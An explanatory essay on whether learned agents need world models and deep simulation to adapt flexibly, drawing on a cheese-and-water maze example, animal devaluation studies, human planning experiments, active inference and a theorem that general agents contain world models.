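# Do learned agents need world models and long-horizon simulation to plan flexibly?

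## What it means to plan flexibly with a world model

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and whose actions affect what it observes next. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot, and a language model that books a flight by filling in website forms. An agent plans when it chooses an action by working out where the available actions lead. A world model is anything that predicts what state follows when an agent takes a given action in a given state, so it is the obvious tool for planning.

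In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) says that a creature with such a model can try out candidate actions in imagination instead of relying only on slow trial and error. This idea has led to a stronger claim, now common, that an agent can change its behaviour promptly in response to new goals, rewards or facts only if it has learned a world model and uses it to simulate the results of alternative actions far into the future. That claim combines several others, some of which could be true while others are false, and a very small maze is enough to illustrate this.

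### A maze with cheese and water

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. In a simple example, an agent can turn left into a room with cheese, for a reward of 4, or right into a room with water, for a reward of 2. The run ends when it enters either room.

The start point and the two rooms are the states of this small world, and the two turns are the actions. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here every such probability is 1 or 0; on a slippery floor a left turn might lead to the cheese only nine times in ten. The reward R(s) is the number that measures how good it is to be in a state at that moment: 4 with the cheese, 2 with the water, 0 at the start. A policy is the rule by which an agent maps what it has observed, and its goal,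 to an action. "At the start, turn left" is a complete policy for this maze. (The maze agent can see which state it is in. A robot with a camera usually cannot, and has to act on the history of what it has seen.)

Value is the quantity that makes delayed rewards manageable. The start point pays nothing, yet it is a good place to be, because the cheese is one turn away. The value of an action is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking it, and later rewards usually count for less: the agent multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, gives the standard recursive form, which for an agent that always goes on to choose the best action reads

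Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is thus the reward now, plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. In a room that ends the run, the value is just the reward. With γ = 1 the left turn has value 4 and the right turn 2. With γ = 0.9 the figures are 3.6 and 1.8, and left still wins. Discounting changes the choice only when the distances differ enough: cheese eight steps away would be worth about 1.72 at the start, slightly less than water one step away. The maze needs no discounting, so γ can stay at 1.

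### Stored values and recomputed values

There are two quite different ways for an agent to arrive at the numbers 4 and 2.

A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. In a maze, for example, it tries left and right many times, and after each run it moves its estimate for the turn it took a fraction of the way towards the reward it received. It ends up with a value for each turn, such as 4 for left and 2 for right, but no record of which room each turn leads to or what reward is there. A model-based agent learns which turn leads to which room and what reward each room holds, and calculates the values from these. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe the contrast as one between caching, where the agent retrieves stored values, and search, where it computes the same values when it needs them.

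As long as nothing changes, the two agents behave the same way. Suppose the cheese goes stale while the agent is away from the start. Someone places the agent directly in the cheese room, where it finds that the cheese is now worth only 1, and later returns the agent to the start. The model-free agent still turns left because its stored values are 4 for left and 2 for right. It updates the value for left only after turning left, so finding the stale cheese another way did not change that value. The model-based agent uses the cheese's new value in its calculation, compares 1 with 2, and turns right.

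The model-free agent does eventually relearn by trial and error. If each left turn closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and the true one, the stored value drops from 4 to 3.7, then to 3.43, and falls below 2 after the eleventh stale meal. Relearning is even slower in a longer task because, as Daw and colleagues point out, the agent typically has to repeat the whole path from decision to outcome several times for each value that needs revising.

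Daw observes that storing long-run values makes decisions easier but learning harder. One-step facts about a maze are easy to learn, but planning with them takes a lot of computation. With two actions at each of twenty steps, there are over a million paths to compare. A model-based agent therefore usually has to ignore some paths, and it may miss a prize or a pitfall on one of them. It can also search a few steps ahead and use a stored value for whatever lies beyond. So Daw and colleagues treat model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum, and much of modern practice falls between them.

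### Testing for flexibility

An agent chooses flexibly with respect to a change if its first choice after learning of the change fits the new situation, without relearning by trial and error at the point of choice. The choice is value-sensitive if it follows what the outcomes are worth now rather than what they were worth in training. In the stale cheese example, turning right in the maze is both flexible and value-sensitive. Psychologists developed this kind of test on rats well before anyone applied it to artificial agents.

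A change tests whether an agent can plan flexibly only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must have had some way to learn of the change, since planning cannot reveal that cheese has gone stale in a room the agent has not visited or heard about. Second, the agent must not have rehearsed the change. Suppose an agent spent half its training hungry and half thirsty, and stored a separate set of values for each state. It will switch from cheese to water as soon as it becomes thirsty, which will look like planning even though the agent has only switched to its other set of stored values. Niv, Joel and Dayan suggest in *A normative perspective on motivation* that habits can steer behaviour properly only in the motivational states that held during training. The informative test is therefore a need or a price that is new to the agent.

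The definition deliberately describes behaviour and leaves the mechanism open. Daw warns against confusing the observation that an animal's lever-pressing tracks the current value of food with a theory about what kind of knowledge produces that behaviour. If "flexible" meant "computed from a model", the claim that flexibility requires a model would be true by definition.

Changes also come in two kinds, and the maze can show both if a short passage is added between the start and each room. The left turn then leads through the left passage to the cheese, and the right turn leads through the right passage to the water. In reward revaluation, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth, as before. A change of goal also counts, because an agent that stops wanting cheese is in the same position as one whose cheese has gone stale. In transition revaluation, the experimenter changes what leads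 to an outcome. For example, the cheese stays at 4 and the water at 2, but the doors are swapped so that the left passage opens on the water and the right passage on the cheese. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for human participants with the same structure. They first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and finally say which opening image they prefer. They don't see the opening images again before choosing, so they have had no chance to update anything they stored about those images.

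| What changed while the agent was away from the start | Stored values (left, right) | Choice from stored values | Recomputed values (left, right) | Choice from recomputed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 2 | left | 4, 2 | left |
| Cheese fell to 1 | 4, 2 | left | 1, 2 | right |
| The passages swapped rooms | 4, 2 | left | 2, 4 | right |

Stored action values fail both tests and full recomputation passes both, but an agent can also pass one and fail the other. Suppose an agent stores which room it will end up in after each turn, and looks up only the current worth of the rooms. It adapts at once when the cheese goes stale, but not when the doors swap. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) built the experiments in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* around this difference. A report that an agent "adapts" is therefore of little use unless it specifies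 the change.

### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has lately spread well beyond reinforcement learning, to systems that generate video and systems that generate 3D scenes for a person or robot to move around in. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that sells such systems, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI and sorts its uses by output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce a representation of the world's state that programs can compute with, and planners produce actions. The essay also traces the term's technical meaning to the loop of action, state and observation that underlies reinforcement learning.

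To be useful for planning, a predictive model needs to take an action as an input. Suppose that a video generator has learned from clips of a maze in which agents nearly always turn left. If asked to continue a clip that stops at the start point, it will probably show a left turn. Even if the video is realistic, it doesn't show an agent what a right turn would lead to. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* draws a similar distinction, saying that OpenAI's Sora and similar video generators are not all world models in the sense that matters for decisions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is closer, since it generates scenes frame by frame in response to a user's or an agent's actions, although it predicts images and not the underlying state. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents, is a clear case because it learns how a compact internal state changes with each action and trains its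 policy on imagined sequences of such states. World Labs' Marble produces scenes with solid geometry that a physics engine can use, but the geometry alone does not predict what happens when something moves. A planner outputs an action, and the rule that produces that action is already called a "policy" in reinforcement learning.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decision-making. That is reasonable for a survey, but it gives almost any competent agent a world model, so the claim that flexible agents need one is almost certain to be true. Under the narrower definition, a prediction of the state that follows from a given state and action, the claim could turn out to be false.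 The narrower definition also separates the world model from the reward, though an agent needs to know both to plan. Daw and colleagues include the worth of outcomes in the model, whereas under the narrower definition stale cheese changes the reward and only the swapped doors change the world model.

### Five questions in one claim

An agent could make the right turn every time without computing anything if it had a table with an entry for every possible value of cheese and water. One could say this agent has no model, but the table arguably contains the layout of the maze, since an observer could work out the layout by varying the value of the cheese and watching which turn the agent takes. Researchers say an agent has an implicit world model when they can recover one from its behaviour or internal activity, even though nobody built a separate part for it.

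To simulate is to apply a model repeatedly and produce a sequence of future states, called a rollout. An agent can also use a model without simulating. Daw notes that the recursive equation ties all the values together, so a network could settle on all of them in parallel without tracing any path from the present state. An agent might also simulate before it has to choose. While still away from the start, it could rehearse left turns in its model and lower the stored value from 4 to 1. It would then pass the test by acting on the stored value, with no simulation at the moment of choice.

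How far ahead an agent must simulate seems to depend less on how distant the reward is than on how far it must look to reach a stored value that is still correct. In the original maze, one step is enough. In the maze with passages, an agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on the left passage's stored value of 4 goes left to the stale cheese, even if its model of the maze is perfect. It needs either a second step of simulation or an updated value for the passage. The term "long-horizon" is therefore ambiguous, because it can describe the distance of the outcome or the length of the simulation.

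Must the simulation be counterfactual in the strict sense? If an agent went left yesterday, a strict counterfactual is what would have happened had it turned right on that run, with everything else about that day held fixed. What a right turn would lead to now is a different question, although people often call any "what if" a counterfactual.

Zhu argues that a world model need not be a separate component that a planner consults, as textbook diagrams show it, because a policy and a world model can both be conditional predictions drawn from one joint distribution over actions and future observations. For example, a single network trained on records of maze runs could predict the turn from the start point (a policy), the room from the turn (a world model), or the turn from the room (inverse dynamics). The network need not have separate parts for these predictions, so an engineer who finds no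 component labelled "model" can't tell from that alone whether the agent has a world model.

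## The evidence that animals and humans plan by simulation

Like engineers studying learned agents, psychologists studying rats and people cannot directly identify a model inside them, so they have to infer one from behaviour. In 1943 Craik proposed that an organism has a "small-scale model" and that it runs this model forward, but he relied mostly on argument. The evidence that organisms have a model came earlier, and is stronger, than the evidence that they run it forward.

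### Learning a maze before there is any food in it

Much of the early evidence came from Edward Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley. In an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found food for the first time on the eleventh day. From the next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food all along.

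Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout while wandering about but showed it only once they had a reason to use it. The result was hard to reconcile with Edward Thorndike's rival "law of effect", which held that reward strengthens an animal's tendency to repeat whatever it did just before. By that theory, the rats should have learned almost nothing in ten days without food in the maze. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) treats Tolman's finding as a cornerstone of the field because it suggests that rats build a map from free exploration and later plan with it. The evidence for the map is stronger than the evidence for the planning. One rewarded run changed the rats' behaviour throughout the maze, which is hard to explain if learned values spread back from the food only one junction at a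 time, but the error counts do not show how a rat used the map to choose a turn.

### Making the food worthless

The disagreement between Tolman and Thorndike is easier to test with a lever than with a maze. Drummond and Niv (2024) set out what each theory implies for a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. On Tolman's account, the rat has learned that pressing produces food, so it should press less once it no longer wants the food or once pressing no longer produces it. On Thorndike's account, reward has only stamped in the habit of pressing and the rat has learned nothing about the food, so a change in the food's value should make no immediate difference.

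Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran the test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and also received a second type regardless of what they did. The free food came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly with the earned food within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it delivered nothing.

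The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less. They could not have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because the lever delivered no food during the test. A general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference either, because the control rats had also acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was of comparable strength. The rats must have stored some link between the lever and that particular food.

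This is reward revaluation, as with the stale cheese, and it rules out an agent that acts only on stored action values. It does not show that the rat simulates, because the rat could combine two facts, that pressing brings the pellet and that the pellet is now disgusting, without imagining a sequence of events. A stored prediction of the states that eventually follow from pressing would also be enough, and Momennejad and colleagues found signs that people use such predictions.

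The rats also stop passing the test after enough practice. In a 1982 study by Adams, some rats earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others earned 500 before the experimenters devalued the food. The rats with 100 rewards then pressed less. Those with 500 pressed as much as equally trained rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it is sensitive to the value of its outcome, and habitual if it is not.

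### Two controllers and one lever

Animals can lose flexibility once they know a task well. To explain this, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain runs two controllers in parallel. One searches a tree of possible futures, the other retrieves cached values, and the brain acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time.

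The two estimates go wrong for different reasons. Tree search makes good use of scarce experience, since one new fact about the task immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. But search is laborious, so brains have to take shortcuts, which in the model add noise that builds up with every step of the search. Cached values avoid this noise because the animal only has to look them up, but they become accurate slowly, since each is updated from the cached value of the next state, which may itself still be wrong. In the model, the animal also expects the world to change, so old experience gradually loses its relevance and neither controller ever becomes fully certain.

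In their simulations, the tree is more certain than the cache early in training and controls lever pressing, so the simulated rat responds to devaluation. A lever press is two steps from the food, because the rat still has to go to the food tray (the "magazine"). The extra step adds noise to the tree's estimate, and with enough practice the cache becomes more certain and takes over. Going to the magazine is only one step from the food, so the tree stays more certain for that action. The tree also stays more certain when a rat has two actions that earn different foods, because the rat then has less experience with each action, which reduces the cache's certainty more than the tree's.

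Real rats show much the same pattern. Their lever pressing stays sensitive to devaluation after long training if there are two actions and two foods. Their magazine visits seem to stay sensitive too, though Daw and colleagues concede that this evidence is less persuasive, because the effect in the experiment they draw on reached significance only when several groups of rats were pooled. Experiments that damage specific brain regions support the theory more firmly. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. If a single mechanism produced both sensitive and insensitive behaviour, it would be hard to explain why each kind can persist when damage removes the other.

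On this account, acting from habit is sensible when the cached value is the more reliable one. The theory also identifies a disadvantage of looking further ahead that the common claim about long simulations leaves out. The data cannot show that the flexible controller is a tree search, because the deepest search in these tasks is two or three steps, and at that depth it is very hard to distinguish a search from a lookup of the expected food using behaviour alone.

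### A task that separates the two strategies in people

In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter makes one change and runs one test. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to reveal the player's strategy on every trial. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of a two-stage game. A player first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, and B did the reverse. On either screen the player chose again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so players always had something new to learn.

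Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because picking A led to a win. A player who uses the transition probabilities raises their estimate of blue's value, and B is the choice that usually leads to blue. If that estimate rises by 0.1, A gains 0.03 and B gains 0.07, so this player should lean towards B.

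| Previous round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | more likely to repeat | more likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, win | more likely to repeat | more likely to switch |
| Common transition, no win | more likely to switch | more likely to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | more likely to switch | more likely to repeat |

People used both strategies. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a pure model-free learner would ignore. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each player, the median weight was 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Players varied a good deal, and only ten of the seventeen had a positive model-based signature. Brain scans suggested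 that the two systems were less separate than the 2005 account had proposed. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had taken for a purely model-free signal, reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched the players' choices.

For years most researchers took these results as evidence of two systems working side by side. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparently model-free behaviour came from people who were planning with a mistaken idea of the task. They had not set out to show this. In a short account of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that neither strategy could explain their results, which led them to conclude that participants had misunderstood the instructions. They then replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with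 a story that gave a physical reason for the rare transitions, and the model-free influence almost disappeared. An early poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describes a magic-carpet version with 21 participants and a spaceship version with 24.

A player who plans with a wrong model can make the same choices as a player who uses no model. For example, a player might believe that each character will lead to the same screen it led to last time. After a rare trip from A to blue and a win, this player expects A to lead to blue again and so repeats A. After a rare trip and no win, the player avoids A. Both choices match the model-free entries in the table.

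Kuperwajs and colleagues note that sophisticated forms of model-free learning can also produce choices that look model-based. A player might acquire two habits, "after a win on blue, pick B" and "after a win on pink, pick A", and follow them without predicting anything. The task also gives people little reason to plan. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that model-based planning in the original version earns no more than the model-free strategy. The 39 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how well people can plan. The 2020 results do make it likely that most people who understand the game use its structure, but they address only whether people have a model, not how they compute with it.

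### How many moves ahead people look

A task with two stages is too short to show how deeply anyone plans. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger relative of noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The rules are quick to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

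Planning depth can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred it from players' moves. Their computer model of a player gives each position a quick score from features such as three pieces in a row. It then repeatedly extends the line of play that looks best so far, drops branches that look poor, and occasionally overlooks a feature, as people do. They fitted this model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the resulting search tree, counting both sides' moves. The method depends on the model being roughly right, so they tested it on data they had not used to fit it. The model predicted 41 per cent of players' moves, far above chance, and its search trees predicted how long players took and which squares they looked at.

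The estimated planning depth was four to six moves. In a learning experiment, thirty people played over five sessions, and their depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in all. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The authors attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also grew with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

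The absolute figure warrants some caution. It is higher than players' own impressions and some earlier studies suggest, and van Opheusden and colleagues explain that their model often keeps searching after its choice has settled and plans the later moves only loosely. People searched deeper with a limit of 20 seconds per move than with 5 seconds but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

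People may plan much less deeply when a game is new to them. The model in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* searches less deeply than an expert model, which searches to a depth of about five, and it also values positions differently. Studies don't always measure depth in the same way. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people trace a path through a grid to collect gems, and depth is the number of gems they plan for, from one to eight. A plan for five gems may cover far more than five steps, so depth in this study counts goals rather than steps.

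These games give good evidence that experienced players look several moves ahead and that doing so helps them win. But the goal and rules stay the same throughout each game, so the games don't test whether the players who look furthest ahead adapt best when something changes. The devaluation experiments do test adaptation, but they require very little lookahead.

### Signs of simulation in the brain

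The most direct evidence that animals and humans simulate step by step comes from brain recordings, which Kuperwajs and colleagues review. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses at a junction, these cells fire in sequences that represent places further along the paths it could take, and the sequences correspond closely to where it then goes. In people, researchers using magnetic recordings have found similar sequences at 40 to 200 milliseconds per step, and a slower process at about 800 milliseconds per state, which is perhaps closer to what deliberation feels like. It is unknown whether the fast and slow processes do different jobs.

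This is about as close as anyone has come to observing Craik's model in use, but the link with choice is mostly a correlation. The reviewers cite evidence that simulation takes place during deliberation, but also when a reward arrives and while people rest between trials. So people who choose correctly after a change may have done the simulation earlier, during a rest, and a test that measures only the choice cannot distinguish them from people who planned when they chose.

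### Active inference and the idea of depth

Some theorists distinguish deliberation from reflex by how far ahead an organism simulates. The idea comes from active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, in which perception and action both keep an organism's observations close to what its model predicts. That model includes the organism's preferences, so an animal that needs to stay warm "expects" to be warm and acts to make the expectation true.

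To choose, the agent scores whole courses of action. Active inference calls each of them a policy, although it is usually a fixed sequence of actions, so "plan" is the better word here. In its standard form, the score of a plan π is its expected free energy:

G(π) = − Σ E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ] − Σ E[ ln P(o) ]

The sums run over future time steps, and E averages over the observations o that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. Q(s | π) is what the agent expects the state of the world to be at that step, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe after also seeing o. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second belief departs from the first, so the first term favors plans that the agent expects to learn from. In the second term, P(o) is high for observations the agent prefers, so the term favors plans that lead to them, and ln P(o) acts as the reward does in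 reinforcement learning. The agent favors plans with lower G, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(−G), often with a factor that sets how strong this preference is.

Suppose an agent wants cheese and thinks it is equally likely to be in the left or the right room. Looking through a window that shows where the cheese is scores ln 2, or about 0.69, on the first term, although it brings no food. An agent that counted only preferred outcomes would have to plan at least two steps ahead, to when it enters the correct room, to value looking through the window.

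An agent's planning depth is the range of futures it can score. *Conscious active inference I*, an otherwise speculative paper about consciousness, uses "temporal depth" for the length of time an agent can consider and "counterfactual depth" for the number of possible trajectories it can consider. Most of these trajectories are not strictly counterfactual, since they might still happen.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, base an account of cognition on this idea. They argue that adaptive flexibility alone is too generous a test of cognition, since even bacteria adjust their behaviour to their surroundings. On their view, cognition depends on the kind of model an organism has. A shallow model lets it correct a disturbance as it occurs, much as a reflex does, and a somewhat deeper one lets it prepare for a disturbance in advance. Deliberation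 begins when the model lets the organism detach itself from the present and compare the consequences of different actions, including those it never takes.

The proposal clarifies the intuition that a planner does more than react, and engineers have since built deep active inference agents for long-horizon tasks. It also treats the difference between planning and reacting as more gradual than a model with two competing controllers would. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, explain reflex-like, habitual and goal-directed behaviour within one scheme. In this scheme, precision, roughly the confidence placed in a prediction, regulates the balance between habit and deliberation.

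Active inference supports the claim that flexibility requires deep simulation less strongly than it first appears to. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it now finds disgusting has changed its behaviour without relearning, but a model that looks one or two steps ahead is enough for that. The theory also defines every agent as having a predictive model, so its success in describing an animal cannot show that an agent without one would have failed.

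## Whether a general agent must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, roughly, that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can calculate from its choices alone how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The agent must therefore hold that information in some form, even if nobody built a model into it. The proof assumes only that the agent performs well and nothing about how it works, so it also applies to agents nobody has tested. Experiments cannot establish that flexible behaviour requires a world model, because there is always another animal or network design to try.

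### Older arguments for and against models

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent that constantly senses and reacts to its surroundings does not need an internal model of them, because it can observe them directly. For example, a robot that turns away whenever it touches a wall can find its way out of a cluttered room without a map. Richens and colleagues take Brooks to mean that all intelligent behaviour could arise from sensing and reacting, and they grant that the success of model-free agents across many tasks largely supports this view.

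People often cite the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," as proof that controllers need models, but its theorem establishes much less. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with a room. Richens and colleagues explain that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model. A policy that takes the same action in every state would also count, although it reflects nothing about the environment.

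Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out another gap in the original theorem, which covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". They fix this by changing what it means to have a model. For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer lists combinations of thermostat state and room state that are within the limits and lead only to combinations on the list. When the heater is on, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is in one of the states listed alongside "heater on". Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every room state that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

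Every good regulator then has a model, but the observer supplies much of it. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, and doubt that anyone should take seriously the idea that it has beliefs. It has only one state, so its single "belief", that the door is where it should be, never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Because even a doorstop can keep one condition steady, that requirement is too weak to settle the dispute with Brooks. Richens and colleagues instead require one agent to pursue many different goals in the same environment.

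### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The maze with cheese and water meets this last condition only if each room has a way back to the start, so we assume each room does. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward.

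The simplest goals require the agent to reach one of a set of states, take a certain action, or both, either now, at the next step or eventually (with no deadline). A sequential goal is a list of these sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A composite goal joins several lists with "or", and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, each of which must succeed, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, the robot has to know roughly how likely each option is to succeed.

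The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same goal and the same history of states and actions always produce the same action. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem places no conditions on the agent's training or architecture, or on whether its preferences are rational.

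Under these assumptions, for any depth n greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

### Recovering a probability from a series of bets

Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by varying the agent's goal, much as an observer could work out the maze's layout by varying the value of the cheese. For example, the observer might want to recover the probability that a left turn on the slippery floor leads to the cheese, which is nine in ten.

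The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Over its next ten left turns from the start, it must reach the cheese either at most k times or more than k times. Each option requires a different first move, so that move shows which option the agent has chosen. The agent then repeatedly returns to the start and turns left until it has made ten attempts. It can always get back, and there is no deadline, so the only uncertainty is in the slippery turn. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

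| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than k |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than k |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | at most k |

As the observer raises k from zero, a perfect agent changes its bet at k = 9. The observer divides 9 by the ten attempts and gets 0.9.

An imperfect agent may change its bet at a different point, but it can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the better one's. At k = 9, the worse bet has a 0.35 chance and the better one 0.65, a ratio of about 0.54. An agent with δ = 0.1 must therefore switch at k = 9, while one with δ = 0.5 could wait until k = 10, and the observer would then estimate the probability as 1.

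The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let m be the number of attempts, X the number of successes and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. The two bets on either side of the switch imply that X ≥ k* and X ≤ k* each have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this is one half, so k* is the median. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. So if k* lies t standard deviations from the mean of X, then t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The mean of X is mP and its standard deviation is √(mP(1 − P)), so k*/m differs from P by at most √(P(1 − P)/(m(1 − δ))). Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for making the turn and one for its result, and the first move adds another, so the depth is n = 2m + 1. Substituting (n − 1)/2 for m gives the bound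 in the theorem.

### How accurate the model has to be

The bound gives quite different guarantees for common and rare transitions.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Attempts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 250 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5001 | 2500 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |

With ten times as many attempts, the error falls by a factor of about three. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which need only achieve a tenth of the best success rate, must encode a probability of 0.5 to within 0.032 if it can handle goals of depth 5001. At that depth, with 2,500 attempts, one of the two bets is almost hopeless unless k is close to 1,250, and an agent that chose that bet would not reach even a tenth of the best success rate.

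The guarantee is weak for rare events, as the last row shows. The error of 0.021 is about twice the probability itself. Something that happens one time in a hundred has a 78 per cent chance of not happening in 25 attempts, so the best bet is "at most k" for every k, including zero. An agent that believed the event impossible would place the same bets. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals or a positive failure rate may not need to learn rare transitions. A model with such gaps could be a poor basis for decisions in which the rare outcome is a disaster.

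For a transition that always or never happens, the bound is zero. In the original maze, where every turn works, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions with any δ below 1 must encode exactly which room each turn leads to, because otherwise it would sometimes bet on an impossible outcome.

### Agents that look only at the next step

The bound gives the observer no information at depth 1, where its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. The theorem shows that even a perfect myopic agent's choices do not constrain any single transition probability.

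For example, suppose an agent that must be in the cheese room at the next step turns left. An observer learns that a left turn is at least as likely as a right turn to lead there, but both could have a probability of 0.9, or both 0.01. The agent needs to know which action is best for each target, not how likely that action is to succeed. In their proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments where all actions have identical effects, so every myopic policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

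This matters for revaluation tests because the original maze takes only one step. An agent with a ranking of actions for each possible target could switch from the cheese to the water as soon as it was told to, without using transition probabilities. The theorem therefore supports the claim that flexibility requires a model, but only for agents that must weigh longer sequences of steps.

### An experiment with 20 states

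Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then gave the agents goals of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at a maximum goal depth of 10 to 0.032 at 100, and was still 0.031 at 600. With only 500 steps, it started at 0.171 and never fell below 0.155. Testing an agent on deeper goals presumably gives a more precise estimate of what it has learned, including anything it has learned wrongly.

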